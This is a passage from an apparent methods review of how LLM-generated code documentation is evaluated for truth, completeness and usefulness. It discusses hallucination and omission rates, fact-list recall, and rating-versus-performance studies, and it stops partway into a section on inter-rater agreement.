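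Almost all the raters reported trouble when a method calls a function whose code is missing from the excerpt. Both the model and the rater must then infer what the function does from its name. For example, if a method calls a function named `archive`, the documentation might say that the method "moves the lines to the archive". That may be true, but a rater who marks it as supported is relying on the function's name.

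One of the paper's examples of a hallucination is debatable. A Java method borrows a database connection from a shared pool. If a database error occurs, the method sets a variable called `success` to false and returns the connection as broken. CodeLlama 7B wrote that the method returns the connection as broken if `success` is false. Maharaj and colleagues treat this as a misreading of the condition, since the code never tests whether `success` is false before returning the broken connection. But the sentence correctly describes what happens. Careful experts could therefore label it differently, depending on whether they focus on the method's behaviour or its mechanism.

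### Checking only that the names exist

Half an hour of expert time per summary is expensive, so there is an obvious appeal in a check that a program can run. The existence ratio in *DocAgent* is one. An LLM first lists the classes, functions, methods and attributes that a comment mentions, leaving out Python's built-in types and common outside libraries. A program then looks up each name in a map of the project's code:

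existence ratio = names found in the project ÷ names mentioned in the comment

The ratio catches a real problem. GPT-4o mini had a ratio of 61.10% when it received only the piece of code to document, so nearly two in five of the names it mentioned did not exist in the project. Within the DocAgent system, which looks up related code before writing, the same model reached 95.74%. (The table of results also has a column of "verified" names that can't be right, because for two of the five systems it is larger than the number of names extracted. The percentages themselves are probably sound. Each corresponds to a whole number of the extracted names, such as 292 of 305 for the 95.74%.)

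A comment can have an existence ratio of 100% and still be false. Maharaj and colleagues describe a Java method called `getJobID`, which takes a `jobName` and does nothing except return −1. One of the LLMs, Granite-20B, described it as connecting to a database and trying to retrieve the job's ID. A shorter version of the mistake might be "getJobID finds the ID of the job called jobName." Both names are real, so the ratio is 100%, but the method doesn't look anything up. The description was apparently based on the method's name, and a rater who skims the code could easily make the same mistake.

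The ratio can also mislead in the other direction, because a system can improve its score by writing vague comments that contain no names to check. In the comparison, a CodeLlama autocomplete system mentioned only 131 names, while DocAgent, running on a larger CodeLlama model, mentioned 600.

### Labelling clinical notes sentence by sentence

Medical researchers often label single sentences, which they can check against the transcript of the consultation. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 doctors to check 450 notes from 18 experiments, each covering 25 consultations. The experiments tested GPT-4 with different prompts and procedures.

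Two doctors reviewed each note. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it, and a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. If the two doctors disagreed, a senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience decided.

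| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |

There were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, or about 3.8 per note against 0.4. The omission rate was only a little over twice the hallucination rate because the two rates have different denominators. It looks low partly because a transcript contains many sentences that no note should include. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. Draper and colleagues found the same pattern. In their study, 18.8% of hallucinations and 5.3% of omissions were severe, yet omissions accounted for 60% of all severe errors.

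The 1.47% is an average over very different set-ups. One experiment, in which the model first broke the transcript into separate facts, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The average is therefore a poor guide to the rate to expect from any one system.

Asgari and colleagues also sorted the hallucinations by type: 43% were fabrications, 30% were negations (denials of a clinically relevant fact), 17% mixed in unrelated topics, and 10% gave a cause for a condition without support from the transcript. The last type is similar to documentation that invents a reason for a piece of code.

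The article acknowledges that the labelling is subjective but gives no agreement coefficient, so readers can't tell how often the senior clinician had to step in or how much the labels depended on that final review. All the authors and the senior clinicians who reviewed the labels worked for Tortus AI, which makes clinical note software, though that doesn't make the labels wrong.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2025), a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, notes that published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Differences between models and tasks must explain some of that range. But in the ETF data, changing only the unit counted moved the rate from 3% to 32%, so comparing two hallucination rates requires checking what each study counted.

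### Do experts notice errors?

These rates count only the errors that someone noticed. Agreement between raters doesn't show that they caught every error, because two raters who both overlook a false statement still agree.

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, offer some evidence on how much programmers miss. They gave the free version of ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. They checked the answers sentence by sentence and found that 52% contained incorrect information.

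The researchers then gave 12 people a selection of eight questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from a human. ChatGPT's answer was wrong for five of the eight. The participants could search the web and run code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. When asked why, seven mentioned the logical explanations and the thorough, readable solutions. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant relationship between missing errors and knowing the topic.

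This is weak evidence about experts. Eleven of the 12 participants were students, and they rated only 56 pairs of answers. With so few people, a real benefit of expertise could easily fail to reach statistical significance. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they write at least as fluently, and fluent writing helped mislead the participants.

Time may matter as much as expertise. Participants got through about ten answers to five questions in 20 minutes, or about two minutes per answer. The researchers spent about 216 hours on their own labelling, or 25 minutes per answer, although they were also checking other qualities and developing their categories. Maharaj and colleagues' raters needed half an hour or more per summary. If experts have to score hundreds of comments in an afternoon, their ratings may reflect how true the comments look rather than whether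 they are true.

Even with that much time, the researchers did not agree at first on what to mark. Two of them independently labelled 20 answers, and their agreement was 0.45 on Fleiss's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. They discussed their differences, cut their list of categories from 24 to 19 and reached 0.83 on a new set. The 39% miss rate is measured against those final labels, so it leaves out any error the researchers overlooked.

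Planted errors avoid that problem. The organisers of a rating study verify a set of comments, then make some of them false, for instance by changing "oldest" to "newest". They mix these with correct comments and don't tell the raters which are which. The detection rate is the share of planted errors that a rater catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct comments that the rater marks as false.

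Suppose a rater sees 20 comments with planted errors and 80 sound ones, and marks 12 of the former and 4 of the latter as false. The detection rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. If the same rater marks 20% of a new batch of LLM comments as false, the organisers can estimate the true share:

true share = (share marked − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

= (0.20 − 0.05) ÷ (0.60 − 0.05) ≈ 0.27

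So about 27% of the new comments are probably false, rather than 20%. The accuracy of this correction depends on the accuracy of the two rates used to calculate it. With 12 of 20 planted errors caught, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 39% to 78%, so a useful estimate needs many more than 20 planted errors.

The planted errors also have to be about as hard to spot as real ones. Swapping a word is an easy way to plant an error, but more than half of the hallucinations that Maharaj and colleagues classified came from complex code, such as conditions with many parts or recursive functions. A rater who catches every swapped word may still miss a comment that misdescribes a condition. Organisers can make the test more realistic by planting errors that LLMs have made in other comments, once experts have confirmed that they are false.

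## Completeness: deciding what should have been documented

Omissions are harder for raters to find than false statements. A rater can check a statement by comparing it with the code, but to notice an omission, the rater must first decide what the comment should have said. The code alone isn't enough to decide this, because dozens of true statements can be made about even a short function, and a comment that included them all would be longer than the code.

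In the study by Diggs and colleagues, each rater had to decide which functionality was essential. That may be one reason the assembly panel's completeness scores were so unreliable, although the MUMPS panel's scores were reliable with the same rubric.

### Eight facts about one function

The made-up function `trim_log` deletes the oldest lines of a log file that has grown too long. Suppose an LLM writes this comment for it:

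"Shortens the log file at `path` to its last `max_lines` lines (1,000 by default) and returns the number of lines removed. Raises FileNotFoundError if the file does not exist."

Two experts rate the comment. One is a programmer whose code calls the function, and the other is the administrator of the server that stores the log. They consider different facts essential:

| Fact about the function | In the comment? | Essential to the programmer? | Essential to the administrator? |
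|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It cuts the file to at most `max_lines` lines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. It removes the oldest lines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. The limit is 1,000 by default | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. It returns the number of lines removed | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5. It raises an error if the file doesn't exist | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6. It keeps no copy of the removed lines | No | No | Yes |
| 7. It reads the whole file into memory | No | No | Yes |
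| 8. It can lose lines that another program adds while it runs | No | No | Yes |

The comment contains all five facts that the programmer considers essential, so the programmer gives it 4 out of 4 on MITRE's scale. It contains only two of the administrator's five, so the administrator gives it a 2. The experts agree on what the function does and what the comment says, so checking the code more carefully would not bring their scores closer.

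They could avoid this by agreeing on one list of facts before they rate anything. Completeness is then the comment's recall over that list:

completeness = listed facts that the comment states ÷ all facts on the list

If the experts keep all eight facts, the comment scores 5/8, or 63%. If they keep only the first five, it scores 100%, so completeness scores based on different lists are not comparable. The experts still have to judge whether the comment states each fact. One might argue that "shortens the log file" implies that the removed lines are gone for good, but this disagreement is much smaller than the one about which facts are essential.

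### Coverage against accuracy

Recall takes no account of false statements. For those, a study needs precision, the share of the comment's statements that are true. The comment above makes five statements and all are true, so its precision is 100%. Now suppose the LLM adds two sentences:

"It reads the whole file into memory and keeps no copy of the removed lines. It locks the file while running and accepts compressed logs."

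The first sentence adds two facts from the list. The second makes two false statements.

| | Short comment | Long comment |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 5 of 8 (63%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Precision | 5 of 5 (100%) | 7 of 9 (78%) |

The long comment covers more, but it may be worse for the administrator. It still omits only the fact that the function can lose lines from another program, and its false statement about locking suggests that this can't happen.

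LLMs make a higher proportion of errors when they write more. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), the precision of LLM-written biographies fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at around 500. If the number of statements grew in proportion to the length, the longer biographies had nearly five times as many true statements and almost nine times as many false ones. On a second task, describing facts at length, precision fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%. Neither task involved code, so the size of the effect may differ for documentation.

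Researchers differ on whether accuracy or completeness matters more. *ReFEree* (2026), an automatic check for code summaries, deliberately leaves out completeness on the grounds that a false summary can mislead developers however comprehensive it is. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) points out that early measures of factual accuracy mostly neglected recall, although omissions can do similar harm. Precision alone is easy to maximise, since a correct but minimal summary such as "Trims the log" scores 100%.

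### The original comments as the standard

The easiest standard to obtain is what the programmers wrote themselves. Patil, Tirodkar and Gatfane (2025), in *Reliable Inline Code Documentation with LLMs*, had five LLMs add comments to 2,190 Python functions and compared the results with the original comments. They used no human raters. The abstract describes a statement-level evaluation, but the method compares blocks of code, each running from a comment to the next comment or to the end of the surrounding code block.

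If an LLM comment and an original comment have overlapping blocks, they count as a match. An original comment without a match is an omission. An LLM comment without a match is a false positive, which the paper calls "hallucinated". Patil and colleagues then combine recall (the share of original comments matched) and precision (the share of LLM comments matched) in one coverage score:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

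This formula gives recall more weight than precision because the researchers consider a missing comment worse than an extra one. A model with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.5 scores 0.78, while a model with those figures swapped scores 0.55.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best coverage, at 0.72, and CodeLlama 7B the worst, at 0.37. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised CodeLlama's score to 0.50 and barely changed Claude's. Patil and colleagues separately measured the content of the comments by embedding similarity to the originals, and Claude scored 0.49.

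The coverage score measures whether comments are in the expected places. An LLM that wrote "Process the data" above every block that the programmers had commented would get a perfect 1. A true and helpful comment on any other block would count as a hallucination. The score also depends on how well a model follows instructions. The researchers kept only functions with many comments on calls, branches, loops and error handling, and prompted the models to comment on exactly those things. The smaller models often wrote a single description of the whole function instead.

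Original comments may also be poor or missing. *DocAgent* examined 164 popular Python projects created since the start of 2025 and found that only 27% of their functions, methods and classes had documentation.

### Agreeing on the facts first

*DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) used fact lists on a large scale to test AI agents on updating the user documentation of open-source projects after a code change or a reported gap. For the 205 cases that needed an update, the lists averaged 16 pass-or-fail criteria. One criterion might be that the documentation says which of two conflicting settings takes precedence.

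Each criterion has a priority from P0 to P3. P0 is for defects that would force a revision on their own, such as leaving out something readers need for their main task. An update that fails a P0 criterion can't score above 60 out of 100. If it met seven of eight criteria and failed a P0 one, its score would fall from 87.5 to 60. Under simple recall, that omission would lower the score by the same amount as a missing default value.

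LLMs drafted the lists, and a second model challenged each draft. In one case, both models agreed that a program accepts web addresses and leaves them unchanged, but they disagreed about how important it was to document this. The first model argued for requiring it, partly because most of the agents' updates had mentioned it, but then agreed to make it optional because the request and the tests concerned only local files. The fact that most LLMs mention something is weak evidence that readers need it, and comparing the agents' updates won't reveal an important fact that all of them left out.

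For 23 of the updates, Liu and colleagues also had project maintainers approve their own lists without seeing the LLMs'. The LLM lists covered 90.9% of the maintainers' 242 criteria, but the maintainers' lists covered only 59.8% of the LLMs' 361. Of the 137 criteria entirely missing from the maintainers' lists, 76 were routine checks that reviewers often leave unstated. Experts who later saw the LLM lists often accepted criteria they had not thought of. An expert who rates completeness from memory will probably overlook some of the same things.

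The maintainers also disagreed on whether documentation should be comprehensive or offer a simple path through the main task. Only one maintainer reviewed each project, so the study doesn't measure how much two experts on the same project would agree. Each list took a maintainer 30 minutes to an hour, which is a long time for a one-line comment but may be reasonable for a page that thousands of people will read.

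An audit of 1,267 updates found that 45.5% left out a step, decision or check that readers needed to complete their task. Fabricated content appeared in 6.1%, and 36.6% misstated how a real feature behaves, for example by giving the wrong default. Some updates may have had both of these errors. Omissions were therefore far more common than fabrications, but the gap between omissions and hallucinations is much smaller if hallucination includes every false statement.

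### Documentation standards and required sections

With a published standard, experts don't have to list what the documentation should cover for every item. In *Standards-Guided and Dependency-Aware Code-Level Documentation Generation*, Han, Song and colleagues (2026) derived 14 criteria from ISO/IEC/IEEE 26514, an international standard for user information, and 12 from GitHub's documentation style guide. They used these criteria both to generate comments and to score the comments with an LLM judge.

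To test the criteria, Han and colleagues took long files from the official documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and randomly masked 20%, 40% or 60% of the content. The LLM judge's average score fell with each increase in masking under both sets of criteria, and fell faster under the ISO set. They conclude that the ISO criteria are sensitive to structural incompleteness.

The test shows that the judge's scores respond to large random gaps. It is weaker evidence that they respond to missing facts, because none of the 14 ISO criteria is completeness or accuracy. The criteria include legibility, navigation, cultural neutrality, copyright notices and a change log, many of which suit a manual better than a comment on one function. Random masking can damage a document's organisation and readability as well as its content, but a comment that omits memory use still reads well. The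 judge was also instructed to consider only the document and the criterion, so it had no code against which to check for omissions. A better test would delete one essential fact, repair the sentence around it, and compare the drop in score with the drop after deleting a trivial fact.

Other standards specify which sections a comment must have, and a program can check for those. In *DocAgent*, completeness is the share of required sections that are present. The program works out which are required from the code, for instance by looking for parameters and return values. This comment on `trim_log` would probably score close to 100%:

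```
Trims the log file.

Args:
    path: The path.
    max_lines: The maximum lines.

Returns:
    The result.
```

It conveys almost none of the eight facts. The check probably wouldn't require a section on errors either, because it looks for `raise` statements in the code and `trim_log` has none.

The *DocAgent* results show the same weakness. The version that used CodeLlama had the highest completeness score of the five systems, at 0.953, but an LLM judge gave its comments only 2.35 out of 5 for helpfulness. The GPT-4o mini version scored 0.934 for completeness and 3.88 for helpfulness. Atif, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *CelloAI Benchmarks*, checked whether comments on scientific code had an entry for each parameter and return value. Most newer models included nearly all of these entries, but the comments' embedding similarity to experts' comments never exceeded about 0.62.

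### What a task requires

Another way to decide what is essential is to choose a task and see what someone needs to know to do it. In *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) started from features that developers had added to 12 Python projects. An LLM described each feature, and the researchers blanked out an average of seven or eight technical details from each description. Other LLMs then tried to fill the blanks using the project's documentation.

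In one example, one set of documentation supplied all four missing details and another supplied none. An LLM judge that scored the two directly gave both 5 out of 5 for completeness. The researchers chose this example to illustrate their method, but it shows that an LLM judge can give incomplete documentation full marks when it isn't told which details to look for.

With documentation from the best tool, the LLMs filled 28% of the blanks exactly, compared with 26% with the programmers' own documentation and 18% with none. Some of the failures may be due to retrieval, because the LLMs saw only the passages that a search had returned. The blanks may also require details that few readers want. Liu and colleagues tried a question-based test for *DoGBench* and abandoned it, partly because some questions covered only technical details that did not reflect readers' goals.

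Documentation can be complete enough for one purpose and not for another. In *The Code of Theseus*, a coding agent rebuilt 29 Python libraries from an LLM-written statement of what each was for, with or without LLM-written requirements and architecture documents. It also had some of the tests and a description of each library's interface. The rebuilt libraries passed about a third of the remaining tests either way, but their division into modules was closer to the original when the agent had the extra documents (0.63 against 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1). *Remember Your Trace* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It scores completeness by the presence of sections and code elements, and separately tests whether the documentation contains enough information to reproduce the code.

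### What can be missing at each level

The unit that raters score also determines which omissions they can find. A comment on one line can usually omit little except the line's purpose. For comments inside a function, the completeness checklist that Dvivedi and colleagues used includes whether complex blocks of code have comments, so raters must decide which blocks are complex. A comment on a whole function can omit any of the eight facts in the `trim_log` example.

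Documentation for a whole project can omit entire features or the connections between them. In Wang and colleagues' example, the four details depended on code in several files, so comments could describe every function well and still omit these details. *The Code of Theseus* measures project-level coverage by the share of modules, files or types that the documents name. This share is a lower bound on what the documents describe, because they can describe a module without naming it. *CodeWiki* (2025) derives its criteria from a project's official documentation, so anything missing there will probably be missing from the criteria.

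Some omissions are on pages the rater never sees. In the *DoGBench* audit, 13.3% of the updates changed one page but left another page or copy on the same subject out of date. A rater given only the changed page could reasonably call it complete.

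## Usefulness: opinions of help and measured help

A rater can judge whether a comment is true from the comment and the code alone, but its usefulness also depends on who reads it and what they are trying to do. For the made-up function `trim_log`, the comment "Returns the number of lines removed" helps a programmer who wants to report how much a clean-up deleted. It doesn't help an administrator who wants to know whether the function is safe to run while a server is writing to the log.

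Usefulness also depends on what the reader already knows. A true and complete comment is useless to someone who can already see the same information in the code. Usefulness is therefore how much the documentation helps a given reader do a given task, and a usefulness score means little without a specified reader and task.

### The two readers in MITRE's scale

MITRE's rubric names no task, but it does name two readers: an expert for a 4 and an average programmer for a 3. This order makes sense only if every comment that helps an expert also helps an average programmer. Here is one that might not:

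"Non-atomic read-modify-write; concurrent appends may be lost."

The comment warns that while `trim_log` is running, it can lose lines that another program adds. An expert would welcome the warning, because the danger is easy to miss in the code. An average programmer may not know the terms, and won't learn from the comment what the function is for.

One careful rater gives the comment a 4 because it fits the description of a 4. Another thinks a comment must earn a 3 before it can earn a 4, and gives it a 2, the score for trivial functionality, although the warning is far from trivial. The two raters agree on what the comment means, whether it is true and whom it helps. Their average is 3, which on the rubric means that the comment helps an average programmer, although neither rater thinks it does.

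A comment rated 4 is not always more useful than one rated 3. A comment that explains the notation `lines[excess:]` to a Python beginner would get a 3, but a team about to hand the code to beginners would prefer it to the warning, which would get a 4. Asking raters how useful a comment is to each kind of reader would avoid this problem.

The MUMPS panel's usefulness scores still had a reliability of 0.85, so the ambiguity doesn't always lead to disagreement. The four raters may have interpreted the scale the same way, or most comments may help either both kinds of reader or neither. Their agreement doesn't show which reader they had in mind.

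### Opinion, adoption and performance

Researchers can measure a comment's usefulness in at least three ways. They can ask an expert how useful it is. They can ask developers whether they would keep it in their project, or check later whether they did. Or they can give the same task to two similar groups, one with the comment and one without, and compare the results. For `trim_log`, the task might be to predict what a five-line file will contain after the function runs with a limit of three.

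Different measures of usefulness can give different results. A developer may keep a useless comment because company rules require one on every function, or delete a helpful one because it repeats the manual. A reader may also find a comment reassuring without learning anything from it.

Research on code comprehension has a similar problem. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) reviewed 95 experiments and found that the only definition of comprehension was often the chosen measure, such as the time needed to find a bug. A claim that LLM documentation is "useful" likewise needs to specify how the researchers measured usefulness.

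### Do ratings predict performance?

*A Human Study of Comprehension and Code Summarization* (Stapleton, Gambhir and colleagues, 2020) directly compared opinions of help with measured help, using summaries from a pre-LLM neural network. The 45 participants were 35 undergraduates and 10 graduate students or developers with less than five years' experience. Each person read ten Java methods, each with either the original summary or the network's, and answered three questions about each method. Four graders marked the answers from 1 to 5, and the participants rated the summaries on a five-point scale.

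Answers averaged 3.52 with the original summaries and 3.40 with the network's, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.029). Participants' ratings of the two kinds did not differ significantly (p = 0.108), and their ratings were almost uncorrelated with the marks for their answers (correlation −0.022). Stapleton and colleagues conclude that developers cannot tell which summaries help them most.

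This goes further than the data allow. A mark also depends on the person and on the method. A summary might help someone a lot with a hard method, yet they might still answer worse than on an easy method where they didn't need the summary. Accurate ratings of help would then be higher where the marks were lower. The researchers had no group without summaries, so they couldn't measure how much the summaries helped. The effects of the two kinds of summary also differed by only 0.12 points, so there was little difference for the ratings to predict. The result does show that a favourable rating is poor evidence that the person understood the code.

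In *The effect of comments on program comprehension* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026), twenty computer science students predicted the output of 12 short Java programs, some with comments and some without. The effect of comments ranged from a 30% drop in performance to a 34% gain, depending on the program. Only about ten people saw each version, so some of that spread must be chance. The students rated the comments as helpful, but these ratings did not consistently go with better performance.

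Alznauer, Peitek and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for type annotations, notes in the code that specify what kind of data a variable holds. The annotations slowed developers slightly, but nearly all participants felt the annotations helped.

### Professionals and students with GPT-4

In *Can Developers Prompt?*, Kruse, Puhlfürß and Maalej (2024) had 20 professional developers and 30 students use GPT-4 to write documentation comments for two Python functions. Half of the participants wrote their own prompts, and the other half used a menu command that sent a prepared prompt containing three worked examples.

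The participants answered two true-or-false questions about each function before seeing the generated comment and again afterwards. They then rated the comment on six qualities, including its usefulness to developers and its helpfulness for understanding the code. These are the results for the harder function, which converts a date to a standard format:

| Group | Usefulness (out of 5) | Helpfulness (out of 5) | Right answers before | Right answers after |
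|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, own prompt | 3.13 | 3.66 | 12 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Students, prepared prompt | 4.73 | 4.60 | 13 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Professionals, own prompt | 4.10 | 4.50 | 13 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Professionals, prepared prompt | 4.40 | 4.60 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Students found the comments from the prepared prompt much more useful, but both groups improved by about the same amount. The professionals who used the prepared prompt rated its comments 4.6 for helpfulness but got no more answers right than before.

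Two questions are not enough to test understanding well. No group answered twice without seeing a generated comment, so part of the improvement may come from having a second look. The ratings may also reflect something real that the questions missed. Participants pointed out that long prose comments take more time to read and can get in the way of work. A comment that explains a function well on first reading can still annoy people who have to scroll past it every day.

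The difference between the two prompts was statistically significant only among students. Nine of the professionals' 20 successful prompts asked for a "docstring", Python's standard form of comment, compared with three of the students' 30, so the professionals often got text much like that from the prepared prompt. Each group also had only ten professionals, too few to detect anything but a large difference. The result therefore doesn't show that professionals care less about the quality of a comment.

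It is fairer to compare students and professionals who used the prepared prompt, because their comments should have been much alike. The easier function is a single line of code that turns true-or-false values into text. For its comment, the students gave an average of 4.86 for the absence of unnecessary information and the professionals gave 3.5. For helpfulness, the averages were 4.6 and 3.9. The professionals also disagreed more with one another, with a standard deviation of 1.45 for helpfulness against the students' 0.63. These are small groups, but one would expect experienced programmers to get less from an explanation of one line that they can already read. (Everyone had also just written their own comment on the function, which may have influenced what they expected from GPT-4's.)

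### When preference and performance agree

Grandel, Andersen and colleagues (2024) got more encouraging results in *COMCAT*. Their tool of the same name finds places in C and C++ code that need a comment, predicts what type of comment would help and has ChatGPT write it. To test performance, they gave 30 developers, half students and half professionals, code with either COMCAT's or the original programmers' comments.

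| Task | Correct with COMCAT | Correct with original comments | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers about the code | 86.46% | 72.38% | below 0.001 |
| Writing a small function | 82.22% | 66.67% | 0.097 |
| Fixing a bug | 75.6% | 75.6% | no difference |
| All tasks | 83.88% | 71.90% | below 0.001 |

According to the results section, 83.33% of participants did better with COMCAT's comments, though the abstract gives 87%. The time participants took did not change significantly.

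In the preference test, 32 other developers compared two versions of the same code without knowing where the comments came from. They preferred COMCAT's comments to the original ones 66% of the time for single comments and 82% of the time for whole files. They preferred COMCAT's comments to those from ChatGPT without the tool 78% of the time for single comments and 56% of the time for whole files, though the 56% was not significantly different from an even split.

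Preference and performance thus both favoured COMCAT's comments over the original ones. But different people took the two tests, so the results can't show whether developers were helped by the comments they preferred. Grandel and colleagues also ran no performance test against ordinary ChatGPT comments, so the 78% reflects only preference. In the researchers' data, COMCAT commented every function, while programmers had commented only 18.42% of them, so some of the gain may come from having more comments rather than better ones.

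The debugging result shows why a definition of usefulness should specify the task. Grandel and colleagues suggest that COMCAT's comments did not help because they describe what the code does rather than what its programmer intended. If a bug made `trim_log` keep the oldest lines and delete the newest, an LLM might correctly comment that the function "keeps the oldest lines", which would make the bug look deliberate. The original comment, "Delete the oldest lines from the log file", would contradict the code and so expose the bug. The preference test could not detect this because participants answered a single question about which version was better for understanding, editing, debugging or reusing the code.

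### Choosing a performance test

Performance tests can also give misleading results. Kruse and colleagues asked participants whether the easier function in their experiment takes an "iterable", a technical term for anything a program can step through item by item. Right answers fell from 47 to 41 out of 50 after people had read the generated comments. Many participants were confused because the comments did not use that word, so the question partly tested whether the comments and the questionnaire used the same terms.

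Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, examined 14 common measures of how hard code is to understand. They took the measurements from 44 students working on eight Java methods without comments. They did not mainly compare the measures with one another. Instead, they had five professional engineers rank the methods by difficulty, with three rounds to reconsider and discuss their differences, and checked how closely each measure reproduced that ranking. Their coefficient, Kendall's tau, is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order. These are seven of the results:

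| Measure taken from the students | Agreement with the engineers' ranking |
|---|---|
| Time to predict the method's output | 0.86 |
| Time to describe what the method does | 0.71 |
| Rating of how hard the task was | 0.64 |
| Rating of how hard the method was | 0.50 |
| Time spent reading before the questions | 0.50 |
| Time to answer a question about syntax | −0.21 |
| Correct answers to a question about syntax | −0.37 |

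Eight methods make 28 pairs. A tau of 0.86 means the ranking by students' times and the engineers' ranking disagree on the order of two pairs, and a tau of 0.50 means they disagree on seven. With so few methods, the gaps in the middle of the table could easily be due to chance.

The poor results for syntax questions are a warning for documentation experiments. One such question asked whether a constant appears in a condition, which a student can answer by scanning the code without understanding it. An experiment built on such questions would probably find no benefit from even an excellent comment. Some of Stapleton and colleagues' questions have this weakness, such as one that asks what a function's arguments are.

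The students' times for predicting output matched the engineers' opinion better than the students' own difficulty ratings did. This doesn't settle whether performance is a better measure than opinion, because the standard was itself an opinion. The study also measured the difficulty of code, not the usefulness of documentation. To measure usefulness with the same task, researchers would time people with and without a comment and take the difference.

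### Would developers keep it?

Developers' willingness to keep a text is closer to real use than a rating is, but most studies measure it only by asking them. In the CIAO study, De Luca and colleagues used GPT-5 to write architecture descriptions, and 22 developers reviewed the ones for their own projects. Each description took three minutes to generate and cost $1.19 on average. Seventeen of the 22 developers agreed that the description was useful for understanding and maintaining the system. Fourteen agreed that it was valuable enough to consider using in their own project, while three were neutral and five disagreed. Only 11 would use it as a reliable reference for the architecture.

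The numbers are lower for questions that come closer to asking whether people would rely on the text. The contributors' comments suggest that diagram errors are one reason. Thirteen called the diagrams valuable, but diagram errors were by far the most common complaint, with 32 mentions.

Even 14 of 22 may be too high. The researchers recruited participants from their own professional and academic networks, and acquaintances who volunteer may rate a document more kindly than a maintainer who receives it unasked. Twenty participants were researchers or PhD students and only two were software developers. Participants also chose which project to submit, and some projects were tiny (the smallest had 81 lines of code), so they had little architecture to document.

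Contributors also have the least need for an introduction to their own system, so newcomers would provide a better test of usefulness. Someone who "would consider using" a tool may never use it. De Luca and colleagues do report that one participant later used CIAO to help new colleagues at a company learn its internal systems. This is stronger evidence of adoption, but it is only one case and doesn't show whether the newcomers learned faster.

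### Are opinion ratings worth keeping?

A good reason to keep expert ratings is that measuring help takes more time and more people. Participants in the experiment by Stapleton and colleagues needed 45 to 75 minutes for ten methods and one coding task. An expert can also rate several comments on one function in a row, but a test of understanding needs a new reader for each comment, because anyone who has taken it once already knows the function. Testing comments from MITRE's four models, the original comment and no comment would take six new readers for every function, two more than MITRE had on its whole MUMPS panel.

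Some tasks are also too long or too hard for an experiment to measure how much documentation helps. Architecture documentation might save a new employee weeks, but a one-hour experiment would not show this. In the coding part of their experiment, Stapleton and colleagues asked some participants to write a deletion method that was over 100 lines long in the original. None of these participants' code passed a single test with either kind of summary, so the task could not show which kind was better.

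Opinions also affect whether developers use documentation. A developer who thinks a comment is clutter will delete it, even if an experiment would show that it saves time.

The objection to ratings is that researchers often treat them as evidence that comments help, which ratings don't measure. People gave high ratings to comments that did not improve their answers, and students strongly preferred one of two kinds of comment even though both were followed by the same improvement. Most of this evidence comes from students reading short pieces of code, so it doesn't prove that experts' ratings are worthless. But rating comments on MITRE's scale is harder than the rating in these experiments, because an expert has to guess how much an average programmer would gain from a comment. None of the experiments compared such guesses with how other programmers performed.

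Ratings are therefore adequate for filtering out comments that developers would reject and for comparing what experts like. Showing that documentation helps people work faster or make fewer mistakes requires a performance test, but the test need not cover every comment. Researchers could have experts rate a few hundred comments, then have newcomers work with a small sample of the functions, each shown with a highly rated comment, a poorly rated one or none. If the newcomers did no better with the highly rated comments, the researchers would know not to treat the other ratings as evidence that the comments help.

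## How inter-rater agreement is calculated

Many coefficients measure agreement and reliability, and they can give very different values for the same ratings. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022) warn in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that researchers who want to defend a rating method could search for the coefficient that makes it look good.

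The calculations below use made-up scores for ten comments. Two raters, Anna and Ben, score each comment for truth on MITRE's scale, from 1 (entirely untrue) to 4 (everything true).

| Comment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |

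Ben is the more severe rater. He gives four comments one point less than Anna does and never gives one more.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items to which both raters give the same score. Anna and Ben match on six of ten comments, so their percent agreement is 60%. With more than two raters, researchers usually average the figure over all pairs of raters.

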